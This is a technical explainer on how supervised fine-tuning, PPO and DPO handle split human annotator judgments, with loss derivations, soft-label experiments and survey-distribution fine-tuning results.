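# Training on distributional human judgments: supervised fine-tuning versus PPO and DPO

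## Split human judgments and what training can do with them

After a large language model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on answers that people have written, ratings of the model's responses, and choices between two responses. People often disagree about the same item, so their judgments form a distribution, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. A developer can train the model on that distribution or only on its most popular answer.

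Three common training methods treat split human judgments differently. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the average score of the model's own responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. SFT can pass a distribution of human judgments on to a model. DPO can also do this with repeated or fractional votes, and PPO can do it with a reward that scores a whole distribution. The common claim that only SFT can do this is largely right for the standard recipes, but not for these variants.

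Suppose ten annotators, people hired to judge items, look at the same item. Seven choose A and three choose B. A and B could be two answers to a question, such as whether someone in a dispute behaved acceptably, or two responses to the same prompt, with each annotator picking the better one.

### What a label keeps of the ten votes

The complete record of this item lists ten annotators and the answer each chose. A majority vote reduces the list to a hard label, the single answer A, and a vote of ten to nil or six to four would give the same label. A soft label records the shares, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. It does not show who chose B, so nobody can check later whether the three dissenters have anything in common. It also omits the number of annotators. If the ten are a random draw from a larger population, the share of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.014 for a thousand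 annotators.

Annotators sometimes have more than two options. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting human disagreement whose four datasets use different answer formats. In one, annotators judge whether a reply is ironic, yes or no. In another, they choose one or more of three logical relations between two sentences. In the other two, they give ratings on Likert scales (ordered steps), from 1 to 6 for sarcasm and from −5 to 5 for how closely two questions paraphrase each other.

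Averaging yes-or-no votes loses no information about how they split. Seven ones and three zeros have a mean of 0.7, which is also the value in the soft label. On a longer scale, averaging can completely hide disagreement. In the paraphrase data, four annotators compared "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean is 1.25, a weak yes, which is more than two points away from every rating. The soft label puts 0.25 on each of the four ratings.

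Votes on pairs of responses can also record more than which response won. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators per pair chose the response they preferred or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two ratings serves as the preference. Reducing either dataset to a single winner per pair discards the ties, the strength of each preference and the minority's votes.

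That reduction is normal practice. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or give one consensus label. With one annotator per item, there is no minority vote to delete, but a single vote for A looks the same whether people would split 70/30 on the item or all agree.

### How much of a split is signal

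Annotators disagree when they give the same item different labels. Ambiguity in the item may explain the difference. For example, a user might ask a model to pretend to be a database server without saying whether the model should introduce itself or start acting the part. An error is a label with no valid reason behind it, as when the annotator misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Xu and colleagues use the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, which covers both real ambiguity and differences of taste or values. A contested item is one on which competent annotators differ for reasons other than error.

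Split judgments are common in preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, after setting aside pairs on which every annotator had a slight preference or none. They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, often assigning several causes to one pair. Different tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, unclear tasks in about a fifth of both, and errors in 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was just under 0.6), so the exact shares are uncertain, but it seems safe to say that errors played a part in only a minority of cases.

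Some of the variation comes from differences between annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that annotators of the same sentence pairs differ in how often they use each label and in whom they tend to agree with. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate variation due to items from variation due to annotators, and in its case study both hard items and stable individual tendencies matter. Random errors would not produce such patterns. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) also recounts Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that collecting more votes does not remove the split in judgments on whether one sentence follows from another.

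Not every vote is a considered opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or formed one on the spot from the wording. When they removed the least self-consistent annotators from human feedback data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons.

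The seven-to-three vote could mean that seven people would always choose A and three would always choose B, or that all ten are alike and each chooses A 70% of the time. A second round of voting would tell these apart, because people with fixed views would repeat every answer, while people who waver would repeat theirs only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A single round yields the same soft label either way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They object to votes that reflect no preference or that follow the wording or order of presentation. The case for treating disagreement as signal is therefore strong for preference data as a whole but weaker for any single item, at least until someone has looked for errors, for instance by having annotators review the reasons behind each label.

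### A language model as a distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy. If the model must answer the running item with one letter, its policy for that item consists of the probabilities of A and B, which sum to one.

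Training needs a measure of how far those two numbers lie from the human shares. Let q be the human distribution (0.7 for A, 0.3 for B) and p the model's. The cross-entropy is

H(q, p) = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is the average penalty for the model when humans supply the answers and each answer costs the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

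KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

and it equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q, which is the part of the penalty due to the human disagreement itself. No model can remove that part. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, the entropy of a fixed target distribution does not depend on the model under training, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL(q‖p). This is the forward direction. The reverse direction, KL(p‖q), averages over the model's answers instead of the human ones, and the two give different numbers. With natural logarithms, the running item gives:

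| Model's probabilities for A and B | Cross-entropy H(q, p) | Forward KL(q‖p) | Reverse KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.357 |

Both directions of the divergence reach zero only when the model matches the human shares. As the model's probability of answering B falls to zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, because three in ten annotators still answer B. The reverse divergence rises only to 0.357, because it weights each answer by the model's own probability, so B stops contributing to it.

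Supervised fine-tuning uses the forward KL divergence, with the human answers as the target. PPO usually adds a reverse KL penalty, but there q is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model taken before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point and does not use the ten annotators' answers.

### The three methods and their training records

In supervised fine-tuning, each record pairs a prompt with a target response, and training lowers the model's cross-entropy on those responses. The running item can enter as seven records that end in A and three in B, or as a single record with the majority's A. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

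PPO needs a reward model first. Each training record for the reward model is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. The model learns to give each response a single score, so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds of preferring one response to the other (the Bradley–Terry model). A record for PPO is only a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. InstructGPT's 31,000 PPO prompts had no human labels, so PPO could learn about a split only through the score.

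*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model. Each DPO record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, with both measured against the reference model. If a developer keeps all ten votes on the running item, seven records have A as the preferred response and three have B.

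### Input, storage and answers

The claim that a method can or cannot carry a distribution runs together three questions:

- Does the loss, the quantity that training minimises, accept the split, or must someone reduce it to a winner beforehand?
- Does the trained model store the split, in its probabilities or in the gap between two reward scores?
- Do the model's answers reproduce it?

Training can use split votes without producing a model whose answers match the split. Suppose seven of ten votes favor answer A. A reward model could learn from all ten and represent the split as a modest gap between two scores, but a policy trained to maximize the score could still answer A nearly every time. Matching the split is also not always the goal. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but certainly not to assert it in half of its answers.

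A model can reproduce a split in human judgments in two ways. Its sampled distribution is how often it gives each answer when asked the same question many times, such as 70 answers of A and 30 of B in a hundred. Its stated distribution is the estimate it gives when asked about the population, as in "about 70% would say A". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, separated the two with a biased coin. They told models the probability of heads and asked for a flip. The models' next-token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from the given odds, although the same models could state the odds well and write out a plausible run of thirty flips.

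Meister and colleagues measured error on survey questions as half the summed difference between human and model shares, so zero is a perfect match. Anthropic's Opus model of that time had an error of 0.226 when it stated the distribution and 0.325 when it wrote out thirty sampled answers. They call this loss of accuracy from stating to sampling the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". GPT-4's next-token probabilities had an error of 0.550, worse than the 0.363 of a uniform guess.

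*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of answer across nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models still state human distributions more accurately than they sample them. On five-point personality questions, Claude Opus 5's pooled guesses about individual people were 0.73 scale points from the human distribution, while its direct descriptions of the population were 0.36 away. (This is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.) Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, shows the opposite pattern, with 0.43 for pooled guesses and 0.78 for descriptions. A training method can evidently improve one kind of answer without the other, so testing only one can give misleading results.

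Models' sampled answers match human judgments least well where people are most divided. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge 1,618 moral dilemmas, collecting as many verdicts on each as people had given. The models' verdicts were close to the human ones where people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by 0.34 on average, and even the best models often gave the same verdict on a dilemma almost every time.

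### What a developer might want from the split

Whether a model should answer B three times in ten depends on its purpose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, and a 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still sorts the field's methods by them.

Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. On the running item, it would say A in 70% of samples and B in 30%. This suits simulated surveys and pilot studies but is a poor fit for customer support, where the same question should get the same answer. It also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Someone must also decide whose distribution counts, and there is no obvious way to settle that for a general-purpose chatbot.

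A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, so it would answer A for a user who shares the majority's outlook and B for one who shares the minority's. To train one, a developer needs to know attributes of the people who chose B, which the soft label doesn't include. If those attributes are too broad, the model may produce stereotypes of the groups they describe.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. The model presents every reasonable answer, here both A and B. A single response can combine them, so a reward for single responses can encourage this behaviour directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone still has to decide which answers count as reasonable,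 and a careless decision gives a fringe view as much prominence as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could also report how much support each answer has. Such a response contains a stated distribution, and it can be the right response every time, even though a model that always gives it has no variety in its samples.

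## How supervised fine-tuning learns a label distribution

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can train a model to answer A seven times in ten and B three times in ten. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of human judgments for each answer, as long as the training records still contain that split.

### Why the loss is lowest at the human shares

Averaged over annotators, the loss is the cross-entropy H(q, p), which equals the fixed entropy of the human shares q plus KL(q‖p). The loss is therefore lowest where the divergence is, and the divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that log u is at most u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = p(y)/q(y) gives

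−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [p(y) / q(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) [p(y)/q(y) − 1] = Σ p(y) − Σ q(y) = 0

Equality requires p(y) = q(y) for every answer, so the loss has a single minimum, at the human shares.

If a model gives A a probability of 0.99 on the running item, its loss is 0.010 on each vote for A and 4.605 on each vote for B. The three votes for B raise its average loss to more than twice the minimum.

A model computes its probabilities from logits, which are unbounded scores z(y) for the possible answers, with p(y) proportional to exp z(y). The derivative of the average loss with respect to an answer's logit is p(y) − q(y), the model's probability minus the human share. Training approaches the minimum loss by moving each logit against its gradient, which raises the logit if the model's probability is below the human share and lowers it if the probability is above.

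| Model's probability of A | Average loss | Gradient on A's logit | Gradient on B's logit | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.20 | +0.20 | A becomes more likely |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | +0.29 | −0.29 | B becomes more likely |

A model agrees with the most annotators by always giving the majority answer. If 70% of annotators choose A and 30% choose B, a model that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, while one that samples its answers 70/30 agrees only 58% of the time. Cross-entropy loss is still lower for the second model, because the loss is calculated from the model's probabilities rather than its sampled answers.

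The answers reproduce the shares only if the developer samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, a setting called temperature 1. Lower temperatures exaggerate the majority's share. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which turns 70/30 into about 84/16. At temperature 0, the model always answers A.

### Three ways to record the ten votes

A developer can turn the ten votes into training data by keeping only the majority's answer, by writing one record per annotator, or by recording each answer's share of the votes as a probability.

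If the training data contain only the majority's answer, the target is 1 for A and 0 for B. The gradient of the loss on A's logit is then p(A) − 1, which is negative at every probability below 1, so these labels only push p(A) upward. The loss falls from 0.357 at p(A) = 0.7 to 0.010 at 0.99 and approaches zero only as p(A) approaches 1.

In practice, similar items may have different majority labels. This keeps the model from assigning all probability to one label, but the probabilities it learns are still wrong. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that, in a simple logistic model, training on majority labels roughly teaches a classifier how often a majority picks A. Suppose many similar items each get ten votes, and each vote goes to A with probability 0.7. The majority is A on about 90% of them (with ties split evenly), so the model learns 0.90. With three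 votes per item it would learn 0.78, and with a hundred almost 1, so collecting more votes makes the distortion worse if the minority votes are discarded.

Training on one record per annotator preserves the split in their votes. Suppose seven annotators choose A, three choose B, and the model already gives A a probability of 0.7. Each record for A has a gradient of −0.3 on A's logit, and each record for B has a gradient of +0.7. The ten gradients add up to zero, and the gradient for a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3 is also zero. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove more generally that if training draws one vote at random each time, its expected gradient equals the gradient of the soft label. The only difference is noise, which increases the expected squared length of the gradient by 1 − Σ q(y)², where q(y) is the share of votes for label y. This increase is 0.42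 for the 7–3 split and zero for a unanimous item.

The third encoding, which trains on shares directly, needs a change to the loss. Standard fine-tuning uses a target that puts probability 1 on the observed token at every position (*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, 2026). The developer replaces that target at the position where the answers diverge. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), people judged whether objects fitted a made-up category, and the researchers used the share who said yes as the target probability of the token "True", the remainder as that of "False", and zero for every other token. Using one record per annotator needs no change to the loss and can keep information about who cast each vote.

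Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the encodings on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories. They trained an image classifier from scratch and measured its KL divergence from the annotators' vote shares on held-out images. Training on majority votes gave a divergence of 0.575, soft labels 0.356, and single votes redrawn for every pass through the data 0.352. When they shuffled the vote distributions among the images before drawing votes, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance. Each image therefore needs its own distribution, and general exposure to uncertainty is not enough. The study covers one dataset and one type of network, but the similar results for soft labels and redrawn votes agree with the algebra.

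Cross-entropy is a weak loss for rating scales because it ignores the order of the ratings. Suppose every annotator rates a paraphrase 4 on a scale from −5 to 5. A model that puts 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 3 has the same loss as one that puts 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on −5. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, tried losses that compare running totals of probability along the scale, so that probability on a nearby rating adds less loss than probability on a distant one. Their fine-tuned models ranked below their prompted ones, which took second place in the competition. This was partly because the fine-tuned models covered only some of the tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence about the losses themselves.

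### When one vote per item is enough

One vote on an item reveals almost nothing about how people would split on it, but a model can learn the split from single votes on many similar items, because it makes similar predictions for them. Suppose a thousand items resemble one another, people would split 70/30 on each, and each has one vote. About 700 of the votes are for A. If the model gives all thousand items the same probabilities, its average loss is about −[0.7 log p(A) + 0.3 log p(B)]. This is the same function as for ten votes split 7 to 3 on one item, and its minimum is also at p(A) = 0.7.

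This works only if the items share a distribution, or if the model can distinguish those that don't. If half the items split 90/10 and half split 50/50, and the model cannot distinguish the halves, it will learn 70/30 for all of them, which is wrong for every item. The annotators must also be comparable from item to item. If one group labels the questions about manners and another labels the questions about money, the model cannot separate differences between the groups from differences between the topics.

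Memorisation is a further danger. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort photographs into animals and objects after relabelling a random 30% of the cats as objects. Training continued until the network reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs it called roughly 30% of the cats objects and left other animals largely unaffected, although no label marked which animals were cats. The split appeared only across different cats, because Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at the network's top answer for each photograph, which is the same every time. A language model that behaved this way would get the overall share of B answers right on a set of similar questions, but would give the same answer each time it was asked any one of them.

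Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments support the same conclusion. When they redrew each image's vote on every pass through the data, the average loss against the annotators' shares was 0.503. When they kept the same vote for 50 consecutive passes, the loss rose to 0.669, not far below the 0.728 from training on majority labels. A dataset with one vote per item repeats the same vote on every pass, which is a reason to make few passes over it.

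Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, found that using some of the annotation budget for repeated votes helps a classifier match the distribution of human votes. They trained a text classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With one label per item, the classifier was overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 0.41, compared with 0.73 for the human votes. Further training on about 500 items with ten votes each cut its KL divergence from the human vote distribution from 0.799 to 0.180. Those items came from the same collection as the test items, unlike most of the single-label items, so some of the gain may reflect the closer match. With a budget of only 1,000 labels, the divergence was nearly the same with two votes on each of 500 items (0.453) as with one vote on each of 1,000 items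 (0.467).

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once each when the workers are good enough. That advice assumes each example has a correct label, so it does not transfer directly to contested items. With one vote per item, a model can still learn what share of votes each label would get, but a developer also needs some items with many votes, at least to check that the model has learned those shares.

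### Soft labels against majority votes

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give a reason beyond the algebra for training on the shares. They argue that standard practice is mismatched because a classifier outputs a distribution over answers, but developers train it towards a single answer. Where people legitimately disagree, they say, the distribution of votes is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of a hidden right answer.

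They tested this on three datasets. ChaosNLI has 3,113 sentence pairs, with 100 votes each on whether one sentence follows from the other. POPQUORN has 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness on a five-level scale by an average of 6.7 people. The third dataset has 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, with about 50 votes each, chosen to cover the range from agreement to disagreement. For every dataset, they kept an existing model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its numerical representations of the items. They trained one version of the classifier on the vote shares and another on the majority's answer. They searched for the best settings for each version and then trained it ten times.

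| Dataset | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, soft label | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Soft labels improved accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority, on ChaosNLI and made no significant difference on the other two datasets. The divergence from the human vote shares fell by 32% on the photographs and by 13% and 16% on the other two datasets. (Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average, but the mean of the three is about 20%.) The soft-label classifiers' uncertainty also matched human disagreement more closely. The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs.

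One step in their argument is wrong, though the conclusion still holds. They write that the reverse KL divergence is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most popular answer. That can happen when a model is too limited to represent the human shares, but a classifier that can output any distribution minimises both forward and reverse KL by matching those shares.

Soft labels seem to do more than correct the overconfidence that majority labels cause, because they also outperform label smoothing. Smoothing needs no extra annotators. It takes some probability from the majority's answer and spreads it evenly over all the options, by the same amount for every item. Singh and colleagues did not test it, but Kohli (2026) did in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, also using ChaosNLI but training a whole text encoder instead of a small classifier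 on top of a fixed one. The divergence was 0.226 with majority labels, 0.175 with the best of five smoothing strengths and 0.136 with soft labels. Smoothing did not improve the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement, which stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, while soft labels raised it to 0.64.

Smoothing fails because it smooths every item by the same amount. At the strongest setting, its divergence was slightly lower than that of soft labels on the most contested third of the items (0.143 against 0.167), but more than twice as high on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Soft labels also kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20, so the model had not only learned the quirks of one group of annotators.

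A few votes per item give most of the gain from a full vote count. Kohli found that three votes per item gave 81% of the reduction in divergence that a hundred gave, and ten gave 91%. Three votes gave only 51% of the hundred-vote improvement in learning which items are contested, and ten gave 74%. The benefit also depends on how much people disagree. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports larger accuracy gains from soft labels on a more ambiguous set of images than on a clearer one.

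All of these experiments used classifiers that choose from a short list. The result carries over to a language model that answers with one letter, since that is also classification, but less easily to a model that writes sentences.

### When the answer is free text

If the ten annotators write out their opinions instead of picking a letter, the loss becomes a sum over the tokens of each response. It is still minimized by the human distribution, which is now a distribution over whole texts. The share of an opinion is the total probability of all the texts that express it.

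At temperature 0, a model can give the minority's answer if the majority words its answer in several ways. Suppose the three people who chose B all begin with "No", while the seven who chose A begin with "Yes" (two), "Sure" (two), "It" (two) and "Fine" (one). A model that matches these frequencies will give A in 70% of its samples. But at temperature 0 it picks the most likely token at each step, and the most likely first token is "No", at 30%, so it always answers B.

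Real models match the texts only approximately, and a small error per token can allow a large error in the opinion shares. Grouping texts by opinion can never increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the opinion shares is at most the divergence between the texts. This limit is weak for long answers. If responses have 100 tokens and the loss exceeds its minimum by 0.005 per token, the total excess is 0.5, which is compatible with any probability of A from about 0.23 to 0.97. A low loss on held-out text is therefore poor evidence that the model produces the opinions in the right proportions. To check the proportions, the developer has to sample responses, sort them by opinion and count them.

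There is some reason to expect the counts to be accurate. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions, sampled 50 responses to each and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then checked whether the most common answer was right as often as its share of the samples implied. For models trained only to predict text, the share and the accuracy nearly always matched, whether the models answered in a word or a sentence. The proposed explanation is that if a model's top answers have a 70% share but are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making every wording of those answers slightly less likely. Cross-entropy training should find this easy improvement if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

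That condition often fails when a model reasons at length before answering, and in the experiments such reasoning did disturb the match on mathematics problems. Among three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the original and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. However, these questions had correct answers, and the match was an average over many questions. A model could pass this test and still assign probabilities of 90/10 to an item where people split 70/30, if it erred the other way on other items.

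Free text adds a second complication because every token is a target. The model learns the length, vocabulary and tone of the annotators' answers along with their opinions, and the loss has no term that separates style from opinion. If the people who chose B write longer and more formal answers, the model's B answers will be longer and more formal. Most of the training signal is also about wording, since the opinion may depend on one or two tokens out of a hundred.

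Answer length can also change the shares the model learns. The standard loss adds up the tokens, so the first word of each record counts equally. If the training code instead divides each record's loss by its length, short answers count for more. Suppose the seven A answers have 50 tokens each, the three B answers have 200, and the first word already reveals the opinion. At that word the A records have a combined weight of 7/50 and the B records 3/200, so the loss is lowest when the model starts an A answer about 90% of the time rather than 70%. A developer who cares about the split should check how the code weights the loss, or ask for the verdict in a fixed format with any explanation after it.

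### The objection to sampled verdicts

Even if the model learns the label distribution correctly, the result may be unwelcome. If it gives one verdict 70% of the time and the opposite verdict 30% of the time, two people who ask the same question will get opposite verdicts 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and neither can tell from the answer that the question is contested. Someone who asks whether they behaved acceptably wants to know what to think of their behaviour, and a verdict drawn at random in proportion to public opinion is an odd way to tell them. Sorensen and colleagues point out that language models already tend to give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this affects users' own judgments.

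The objection is sound for a model that advises people, but not for one that simulates survey respondents, where variation is the purpose. It applies to the form of the answer, not to training on the split. The developer can keep the loss and change the target text, so that each record for the running item reads something like "About 70% of people would call this acceptable and 30% would not." The model then learns to state the distribution, so every user hears both opinions and how common each one is, and lowering the temperature no longer hides the minority opinion.

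Chat models have already moved some way in this direction. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 disputed yes-or-no questions to versions of Meta's Llama 2 and sampled five responses to each. The version trained only on text mostly answered yes or no. The chat version mostly presented both sides, in responses about eleven times as long, and was more consistent across samples. Meta trained the chat version with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Presenting both sides also gives less information than stating the share of people who hold each view, since a reader cannot tell a 70/30 split from a 95/5 one.

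A drawback of training on stated shares is that the samples no longer vary. A developer who wants varied answers to a closed question must take the stated 70% and use ordinary code to sample answers at that rate. This does not help if the goal is to generate what different people would say in their own words.

Training a model to output percentages also requires several votes per item. With a single vote, each record would have to give either 100% for A or 100% for B. On similar items where 70% of people choose A, the model would learn to output "100% for A" 70% of the time and "100% for B" 30% of the time. Ten votes per item reduce this problem but don't remove it. Exactly seven of ten annotators will choose A on only about 27% of these items, and six or eight will on another 43%. A model that learns these records faithfully will output 60% for one user and 80% for another. Pooling the votes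 of similar items before writing the targets would help, but the developer would then have to decide which items are similar, which the model otherwise learns during training.

Cross-entropy also does not measure how far a wrong number in a text is from the target. When the target is "70%", the loss depends only on the probability of those exact tokens, so probability placed on "60%" raises the loss as much as the same probability placed on "10%". A reward computed from the stated shares could penalize larger errors more.

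Finally, a stated share is a claim about some population, and a share measured from ten annotators may not hold for the public. The target text should name the group it describes, which is unnecessary when the target is a sampled verdict. Some uses also need a verdict whatever the shares are. A moderation system must either keep a post or remove it, so somebody still has to choose the rule that turns a 70% share into a decision.

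## How closely fine-tuned models match human distributions

Fine-tuned language models usually match human answer distributions better than prompted ones, but the size of the improvement depends on whether the questions were in the training data. On new survey questions, fine-tuning removes about half of the avoidable error. On questions from the training data, a model can come close to the human distribution if it is trained on enough answers.

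### Predicting answers to new survey questions

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on American opinion polls. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 multiple-choice questions and about 70,000 pairs of a subpopulation and its answers to a question. The 22 subpopulations include Southerners, Republicans and people with incomes under $30,000. The 3,229 training questions come from a Pew Research Center panel. The other 133, used only for testing, come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. A second test set, OpinionQA, has about 500 contentious Pew survey questions that are not in the training data.

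Each training prompt contains the name of a subpopulation, a question and lettered answer options. The target is the share of that subpopulation that chose each option, and the loss is the forward KL divergence between those shares and the model's probabilities for the letters.

To score the models, Suh and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For ordered options it is

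W(q, p) = Σ |F_q(i) − F_p(i)|

where F(i) is the total probability of all options up to the i-th. Suppose people's answers on a four-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely" split 20/50/20/10. A model that wrongly moves 0.2 from the second option to the first has a distance of 0.2. One that moves the same amount from the second option to the fourth has a distance of 0.4, because the probability travels two steps. With only two options, the distance is just the error in the share, so a 90/10 model is 0.2 away from a 70/30 split.

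A uniform guess over the options is at a distance of 0.178 from the human answers on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey questions. Suh and colleagues call this an upper bound, though a model can do worse by favouring the wrong option. For a lower bound, they redrew respondents at random from the original sample and measured the distance between the new answers and the old ones. Sampling noise alone produced distances of 0.031 and 0.033.

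| Model | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning cut the distance between the models' answers and the human distributions by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The paper reports 46% as the top of the OpinionQA range, but its results support only 40%. If the resampling score is treated as unavoidable, fine-tuning removed 41% to 51% of the avoidable distance. The fine-tuned models were still roughly three to four times as far from the human distributions as a fresh sample of people would be. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may be closer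 before fine-tuning.

More data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the improvement. By extending the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07.

Showing a model examples in the prompt helped much less. Suh and colleagues gave each model the answer distributions for the five most similar training questions and asked it to predict the distribution for a new one. Scores on OpinionQA ranged from 0.166 to 0.186, which is from slightly better than a uniform guess to slightly worse. Modular Pluralism, an alternative method, combines several models, each trained on text from a different community. It cut the error in predicting the most popular answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its distance from the full distribution was 0.285, far worse than a uniform guess. A method can therefore improve at predicting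 the most popular answer while still badly misestimating the share of people who chose each answer.

The gains extended to topics and groups that the training data did not cover. On questions about guns, a topic missing from the training surveys, Llama-2-7B improved from 0.191 to 0.145, a smaller gain than on trust in science, where it went from 0.159 to 0.053. Fine-tuning removed 38% to 54% of the avoidable distance for the 22 subpopulations in the training data. For subpopulations outside the training data, the average reduction was 43%, but the reduction was below 30% for Orthodox Christians and for people whose race the survey records as "other". The last group includes people of many backgrounds, so its opinions are hard to infer from those of the training groups.

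Small groups such as Hindus and Muslims had the largest distances after fine-tuning, at about 0.16 for Llama-2-7B compared with 0.097 for white respondents. Much of that difference comes from the small number of survey respondents in those groups. Resampling alone gives a distance of 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims, but only 0.012 for white respondents.

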